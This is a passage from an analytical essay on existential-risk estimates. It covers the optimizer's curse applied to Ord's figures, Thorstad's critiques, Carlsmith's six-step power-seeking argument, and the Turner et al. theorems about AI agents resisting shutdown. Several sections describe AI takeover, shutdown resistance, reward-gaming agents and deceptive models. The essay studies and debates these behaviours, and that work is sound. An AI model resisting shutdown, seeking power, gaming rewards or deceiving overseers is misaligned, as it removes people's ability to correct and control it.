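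Another version, closer to the comparison between asteroids and AI, has 50 "grounded" threats, estimated with errors of one order of magnitude, and 50 "speculative" ones, with errors of two. The true risks follow the same power law in both groups. In the median case, the top speculative threat looks 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one, but the grounded one is actually about 4 times as dangerous as the speculative one. Ord rates AI as 100 times the risk of nuclear war, so titotal argues that someone who thought the AI figure much less certain could reasonably rank nuclear war higher. Ord's estimate for AI is 100,000 times his estimate for asteroids, a far larger gap than 175-fold, and the simulation doesn't show whether the curse could account for it.

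### What the model implies for Ord's figures

titotal gives no formula for correcting a single estimate, but one follows from the model's assumptions. Let e be the base-10 logarithm of the estimate and t the logarithm of the true risk, so that a difference of 1 is one order of magnitude. Let α be the exponent of the power law and σ the standard deviation of the error in orders of magnitude. Before anyone makes an estimate, the relative likelihood of each t is

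10^(−(α − 1)t).

If the true value is t, the relative likelihood of getting the estimate e is

exp(−(e − t)² / 2σ²).

By Bayes' rule, which combines a starting belief with new evidence, the likelihood of t given the estimate is proportional to the product of the two. Away from the floor, the product is greatest at

t = e − (α − 1) × ln 10 × σ²,

where ln 10 is about 2.3. The most likely true value is therefore lower than the estimate by (α − 1) × ln 10 × σ² orders of magnitude. Because the error is squared, doubling it quadruples the correction.

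Ord said his figures could easily be wrong by a factor of about three, or half an order of magnitude. With an exponent of 2, an error of that size gives a correction of 0.58 orders of magnitude, which reduces the estimate to about a quarter. An error of 1.5 orders gives a correction of 5.2 orders, enough to erase the five-order gap between his AI and asteroid figures if the asteroid figure is exact.

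For decisions, though, the right number is the average of the possible values, weighted by their likelihood. That average can be much higher than the most likely value, because a small chance that the risk is large contributes most of it. The table applies the model to Ord's 10% estimate for AI, keeping the exponent of 2 and the floor of 1 in 10 million.

| Error in the AI figure (orders of magnitude) | Most likely true risk | Average of the possible risks |
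|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 38 | 1 in 20 |
| 1 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 170 |
| 1.5 | 1 in 1.5 million | 1 in 3,700 |
| 2 | 1 in 10 million (the floor) | 1 in 32,000 |

The average is still about 270 times Ord's asteroid figure with an error of 1.5 orders of magnitude, and about 30 times with the two orders that titotal assumes. The model can therefore imply that AI is probably the smaller risk and still give a reason to worry about it more, much as in Garfinkel's slot machine example.

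These results depend heavily on the prior, the assumed spread of true risks before anyone looks at a particular threat. If the prior's exponent is 1.5 instead of 2, an error of 1.5 orders of magnitude leaves the most likely AI risk at 1 in 3,900 and the average at about 1.5%. If the exponent is 1, so that risks are equally common at every order of magnitude, the most likely value needs no correction.

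The correction to Ord's 10% also depends on the floor, the lowest risk a threat can have. If no threat on the list could be less likely than 1 in 10,000, the correction could not exceed three orders of magnitude, and AI would remain at least 100 times as risky as asteroids. titotal says the floor has no effect on the size of the curse. That is true in the simulation, where raising the floor raises the true risks and the estimates together, but Ord's estimate is fixed. The floor also explains much of the headline result. With errors of two orders, the formula gives a cut of 9.2 orders, but a top estimate of about 1 in 100 is only five orders above the floor, so the cut can't exceed five.

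The correction also assumes that Ord had not already lowered his 10% estimate to allow for the weakness of the evidence. If he had, applying the formula would count the same doubt twice. titotal found no sign that people who estimate existential risks explicitly make this adjustment, whereas the charity evaluator GiveWell cut its estimate for deworming programmes about eightfold because it relied heavily on a single trial. Some estimators may adjust informally, but titotal doubts that they would happen to adjust by the right amount.

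### Objections to the model

Under titotal's post, the commenter dan.pandori objected that the choice of parameters fully explains the result. The true risks in the simulation mostly lie within a factor of 100 of one another, while the errors span about eight orders of magnitude, so the errors are bound to determine the ranking. Smith and Winkler (2007) describe this feature of the optimizer's curse in their correction to the original paper, noting that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart.

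titotal answered with the run in the last row of the first table, which used smaller errors and a lower exponent. In an example with those settings, the true risks spanned seven orders of magnitude, yet the median overestimate across many runs was still over a hundredfold. That is a large error, but dividing Ord's 10% by 100 leaves 0.1%, which is 1,000 times his asteroid figure.

The default settings also come close to assuming the conclusion. With an exponent of 2 and a floor of 1 in 10 million, only one threat in a million has a true risk of 10% or more, so a list of 100 threats has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing one. Anyone who accepts this prior must be almost certain, before hearing any argument about AI, that Ord's figure is far too high. Another commenter, Jack_S, complained that the model leaves out high-probability threats by assumption.

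The claim that the errors are large is easier to defend. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal cites a survey in which AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. Most of those answers must be badly wrong. But the spread of a group's answers doesn't show how large the error is in its median, or in the estimate of someone who has studied the subject closely.

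Combining estimates can greatly reduce the error if people make their mistakes independently. If each estimate has an error of two orders of magnitude, the average of 16 independent estimates (taken on a logarithmic scale) has an error of only half an order, and the correction is about fourfold. But if half the variance comes from mistakes that everyone shares, adding more estimates cannot bring the error below 1.4 orders. The correction is then 4.6 orders, nearly all of Ord's gap.

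Much therefore depends on whether people came to worry about AI independently. Jack_S argues that several did, often long before anyone ranked or quantified the risks, and that Geoffrey Hinton, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and Chinese researchers came to the subject from different intellectual traditions. titotal instead traces the worry to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety who considered war with nanotechnology the top threat in 1999 and then switched to AI. His ideas spread through a small community that shaped effective altruism, and Ord worked alongside the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had published Yudkowsky's early work on AI risk. This account could explain why the same few threats top every list, even though repeated runs of the simulation usually rank a different threat first. It doesn't show that people adopted the worry without checking the arguments, and titotal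 concedes that concern about nuclear war is harder to explain this way.

Jack_S also objects that the simulated researcher never learns anything. Real researchers have since seen AI systems with strong hacking skills and signs of deceptive behaviour, and such evidence should reduce the error. In the formula, reducing the error from 1.5 orders of magnitude to 1 would raise the most likely AI risk from 1 in 1.5 million to 1 in 2,000, if the estimate stayed at 10%. titotal doubts that studying the risk has helped that much, because no experiment directly tests the probability of extinction and months of debate in the XPT changed few minds. Even if discussion cut a 50,000-fold overestimate by a factor of 100, the estimate would still be 500 times too high.

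Errors may also be correlated across threats. Someone who underestimates how well people would recover from disasters will overestimate many risks at once, which leaves their order unchanged and so weakens the curse. The curse is stronger when the true risks are similar in size, because smaller errors can then change the ranking. titotal left both effects out of the model and expects that including them would reduce the overestimate on balance, but gives no figure for existential risks.

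The argument assumes that one prior covers every kind of threat, and titotal names this as the point where it is most likely to fail. A commenter, Jim Buhler, pointed out that a person who compares health programmes knows roughly how effective they usually are, and so can distrust an estimate far outside that range. He saw no comparable prior that covers both health programmes and efforts to prevent extinction. The same problem arises for threats. The power laws that titotal cites relate small earthquakes to large ones, or small asteroids to large ones, but they don't relate earthquakes to AI. Choosing the prior is much like choosing a reference class, and Freitas-Groff's classes gave average risks from 0.005% to 6.7%. Someone who starts from 6.7% has far less reason to lower Ord's 10% estimate than someone who starts near 1 in 10 million.

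## Thorstad's criticism of the arguments behind high estimates

titotal's correction applies to any estimate at the top of a list, whatever the arguments for it. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, examines the arguments themselves. In "Exaggerating the risks", a series on his blog Reflective Altruism, he takes a published figure, looks for the reasoning behind it, and asks whether that reasoning could support so high a number. Where it can't, he falls back on the probability that seemed sensible beforehand, which for him is very low.

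*Blog update* (Thorstad 2024) lists seventeen parts of a series. Part 1 is an introduction, Parts 2–5 cover climate change, Parts 6–8 cover a report on AI by Joe Carlsmith, and Parts 9–17 cover biological risks, including any that large language models might add. Thorstad wrote that AI would be the natural next subject, but that his academic papers already covered most of what he was comfortable speculating about.

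Ord estimates a 1 in 30 risk of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics. He describes a series of escapes from laboratories and concludes that even the most secure ones are not safe enough for pathogens that could cause a pandemic like the 1918 flu, or worse. Thorstad (2023), in the post *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, replies that a pandemic on the scale of 1918 would fall far short of an existential catastrophe, so the escapes do little to support Ord's estimate. Thorstad is less convincing on natural pandemics, for which Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe at 1 in 10,000. Thorstad says nobody would expect 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 to include such a catastrophe, but Steven Byrnes objected under the post that the repeats should be of natural pandemics in general, some of which could be far deadlier.

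### How Carlsmith reached 5%

Carlsmith wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It multiplies six probabilities, each of which is Carlsmith's estimate of the chance that a step happens by 2070 if all the earlier steps do. Hadshar quotes the first four.

| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI systems that plan, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at tasks such as research or persuasion | 65% | 65% |
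| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Their power-seeking grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He asks readers not to put too much weight on any of the numbers. He suspects that visions of the future this specific usually turn out wrong, and notes that most of the people he discusses the subject with were already worried about it.

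Modest disagreements about each step have a large effect on the product. Dividing all six probabilities by a little over two would lower the result a hundredfold, to about 0.05%, which is also James Fodor's figure for AI. Fodor argued that Ord had not supported a risk as high as 1 in 10, but his own estimate also depends on a chain of uncertain inputs. If some of them were too low, as Rohin Shah thought, the errors multiply. Lowering Carlsmith's 5% to Ord's asteroid figure would take much larger disagreements, because every probability would have to be divided by about six. The chance that people have strong incentives to build such systems, for example, would be only 13%.

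### From useful power to a takeover

Carlsmith's third and fourth steps depend on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would pursue the same means, such as power and self-preservation. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026), Thorstad argues that people use this name for claims of very different strength. The weakest is that power would help agents achieve many different goals. A stronger one is that many agents would therefore try to get power. The argument for catastrophe depends on a third claim, that many agents would seek so much power that their success would permanently disempower humanity.

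Thorstad accepts the first claim but denies that the others follow from it. He says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Anyone who claims that AI agents would take over has to show that they would care too little about the consequences to hold back.

Carlsmith has replied that people's restraint depends partly on their circumstances. Few people try to become billionaires, because it takes great effort and the odds are poor, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. If an AI agent would get 100 units of whatever it values from controlling the world, 60 from working within the law, and none from a failed takeover, it would gain by attempting a takeover only if its chance of success were above 60%. As takeover becomes easier, humanity's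 safety depends increasingly on the agent's values.

Carlsmith also concedes that instrumental convergence is among the weakest parts of his report. He now sees no clean argument that AI systems would seek power in dangerous ways if they could not take over very easily, only a list of difficulties that become more worrying as takeover gets easier. This is a substantial concession to Thorstad, but it doesn't settle how easy takeover will become.

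Thorstad then considers whether training could produce agents with values bad enough to threaten humanity. Researchers have seen AI agents learn the wrong goal. One, rewarded for having few visibly dry tomato plants, put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Another, trained to open chests with keys, began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad objects that these were simple systems and that their mistakes were nowhere near that bad. Language models understand a good deal about human morality, so they are less likely to take a badly worded goal literally. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, a scenario adapted from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

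That answer is weak evidence because it shows only that the model could recognise the right reply, not what a more capable agent would do over a long task. An agent hiding its goals would give the same reply. Thorstad acknowledges elsewhere in the paper that a system with such goals would have reason to deceive people about them. Researchers have seen leading models behave deceptively, which makes his appeal to what models say less reassuring, although deception in a test is still far from an attempt to disempower humanity.

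### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to settle the matter mathematically. In the best-known attempt, from 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues describe an agent that moves between a limited number of states and collects a reward R(s) in each state s. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards compared with immediate ones. They define the power of a state as

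Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where V* is the largest total reward the agent can collect starting from s, with later rewards discounted, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for where the agent already is, and the fraction stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Power in this sense is the ability to get whatever one happens to want.

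Turner and colleagues prove that a state with more options has at least as much power as one with fewer, under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. Suppose a very patient agent can either shut down, which leaves it in one state forever, or enter a room with three states and stay in whichever it prefers. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and the agent does better by staying on in the other 18. Turner and colleagues infer that such agents would generally resist being switched off, and conjecture that they would also gather resources at the expense of others.

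Thorstad first objects that resisting shutdown is different from seeking control of the world. An agent that wanted to disempower humanity would presumably resist shutdown, but an agent might also resist for other reasons, such as wanting to save whales. Nor would an agent necessarily have to take over to keep its options open. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues that disempowering people could even reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

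He next imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland had 30 states and the room still had three, the highest reward would be in Dreamland in 30 out of 33 cases. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose to go there, and the danger would be easy to remove. One could reply that a clever agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will choose, which also undermines the original argument about shutdown.

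Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, so shuffled versions of those values matter only if it could easily have ended up with one of them. He would help an old woman across the street rather than rob her. Swapping the values he places on those two outcomes would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. His upbringing made some values much more likely than others, and training does the same for AI.

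This objection is persuasive against the 2021 theorem, which doesn't include training. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to account for training. They assumed that an agent learns one of the goals consistent with its training rewards, and showed that under some simplifying assumptions it would still be likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Thorstad expects many of his points to apply to such extensions, but argues in detail only against the original theorem. His first objection does apply to Krakovna and Kramár's result, because that result is also about shutdown.

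### Doubts about runaway self-improvement

Thorstad also disputes the singularity hypothesis, which holds that AI systems able to improve themselves would do so faster and faster until they were vastly more intelligent than people. In a 2025 paper, he argued that the hypothesis's defenders had not justified their assumptions about growth. He discussed his doubts that October with the podcast host Jacob Haimes in *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*.

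AI has since become better at speeding up AI research, which makes it harder to doubt that AI can contribute much to its own improvement. Fast progress now could turn into runaway growth or slow down, depending on how quickly the remaining problems get harder. Suppose the first doubling of ability takes a year. If each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, any number of doublings would fit within five years. If each takes 20% longer, ten doublings would take about 26 years.

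Even if Thorstad is right about growth, Carlsmith's estimate could still hold, because his argument requires only that AI systems become capable enough to gain power over people, whether or not they become that capable by rapidly improving themselves.

### Whether refuting an argument gives a low number

Carlsmith warns that multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps can make a risk look too small. People hesitate to call any step nearly certain, so adding steps tends to lower the result. Ten steps at 90% each give a combined probability of 35%. People may also underestimate the later steps because they don't fully imagine that the earlier ones have happened. But a shorter argument can hide how many things must go wrong.

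Carlsmith's product also covers only one set of routes to disaster. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or a system lacking one of the abilities in his first step might still seek power. He therefore calls estimates based on his premises lower bounds. Five independent routes, each with a 5% chance of disaster, would give a total chance of about 23%. Real routes would overlap and depend on many of the same conditions, so the true increase would probably be smaller.

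In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about AI, argues that Carlsmith's 5% estimate is much too low and puts the risk above 77%. Soares sees survival as the outcome that needs many things to go right. Listing those things and multiplying their probabilities would tend to make survival look unlikely, for the same reasons that Carlsmith's list makes catastrophe look unlikely.

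Thorstad's criticisms don't by themselves show that the risk is low. If an argument for a 10% risk fails, a person should go back to the estimate they would have made without it, which could be 1 in a million or 5%. Thorstad gave a much lower probability than Carlsmith when he reviewed Carlsmith's report, but in his paper on power-seeking he concludes only that the leading arguments do not establish what they need to.

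### Who has to prove what

Thorstad starts from the astronomer Carl Sagan's maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. In *Epistemics* (2023), he applies it to the claim that humanity faces very high existential risk. In *#18 David Thorstad*, a podcast episode from February 2025, Pierson and Gibert asked him what makes a claim extraordinary. He said he just meant that it is implausible, and that the disagreement was then mostly about people's prior beliefs.

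Thorstad supports his own view by noting that many species last for millions of years, and that he knows of only one mammal that disease has driven to extinction, a rat on a single island. These facts are better evidence about natural threats than about AI.

Arbital's *Extraordinary claims* offers a different test. A claim is extraordinary if it includes complicated details without evidence for them, or if it conflicts with deep regularities in how the world works. Important or extreme consequences do not make a claim extraordinary. By this test, Carlsmith's full six-step story needs more support than the general claim that people might lose control of systems more capable than themselves.

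Thorstad objects to a pattern he calls "regression to the inscrutable". As researchers study the threats that are easier to assess and find them unlikely to end humanity, they place more and more of their confidence in the threats they are least able to study. Garfinkel noticed a similar pattern but thought it could be reasonable. Pierson and Gibert defended it to Thorstad in much the same way, contrasting AI with asteroids and climate change, which scientists can assess. Thorstad also included asteroids in his own list of threats that people had examined and found unlikely to destroy humanity.

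He agreed with them that if someone already knew the total risk this century was high, ruling out the familiar threats would mean that the danger lay elsewhere. But he sees no independent evidence that the total is high, so he thinks each threat that turns out to be small should lower people's estimates for the rest. The discussion included the example of a book of 50 sentences. A reader who knows that one sentence is false, and has checked that the first 49 are true, should conclude that the last is false. A reader who knows of no error should become more confident in the last sentence with each one that checks out.

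The second reader's reasoning works because the same author wrote every sentence, so her accuracy on 49 of them is evidence about the fiftieth. Asteroids and AI have much less in common. The fact that no large asteroid is heading for the Earth is almost no evidence about whether people can control advanced AI. Earlier failed predictions of technological doom are more relevant, and Thorstad cites Yudkowsky's early fear of self-replicating nanobots. But these failures count mainly against people who made those predictions or who reason similarly.

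Pierson and Gibert brought up Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 for all existential risks and recalled that Thorstad, if pressed, would give a number a couple of orders of magnitude lower, which would be about 1 in 600. AI risk within that total could still be more than a thousand times Ord's asteroid figure, but Thorstad did not say how much of the total he would assign to AI.

Ord refuses to start with a probability near zero and wait for proof, but Thorstad defends the low starting point in Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025). Thorstad argues that people could make endless strong claims about the future, and that most of them must have tiny probabilities because they can't all be true. His example is a dictator named Carol who tortures everyone for a very long time. He says nobody should give that even a 1% chance merely because it would be terrible.

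The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replied in the comments that Thorstad was "stacking the deck". He argued that people reasonably disagree about what is implausible before seeing the evidence, and that anyone who wants to change another person's mind, sceptics included, has to offer an argument. Chappell seems right that neither side's starting point is correct by default. But Thorstad's example shows that an estimate as high as 10% needs a positive reason beyond the difficulty of ruling something out.

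Huw Price, a philosopher who co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, approaches the burden of proof from the size of the harm. On his view, the worse a possible outcome is, the less evidence people need before they take it seriously. Suppose a precaution costs the equivalent of 1,000 lives and would remove a tenth of the risk that all 8 billion people die. It is worth having if the risk, p, satisfies

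p × 0.1 × 8 billion > 1,000,

which means any risk above 1 in 800,000. A precaution that costs the equivalent of a million lives would need a risk above 1 in 800.

Thorstad would reply that the probability of a poorly supported claim may be far below either threshold. Price's principle can't settle that, because it sets how probable a harm must be to justify action, and a larger harm does not make the harm more likely. The principle allows a government to fund AI safety research on much weaker evidence than it would need to ban a technology, and the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor ask for matter more for a ban. The asteroid search already follows this logic, since Congress ordered it without anyone having to argue that an impact was likely.
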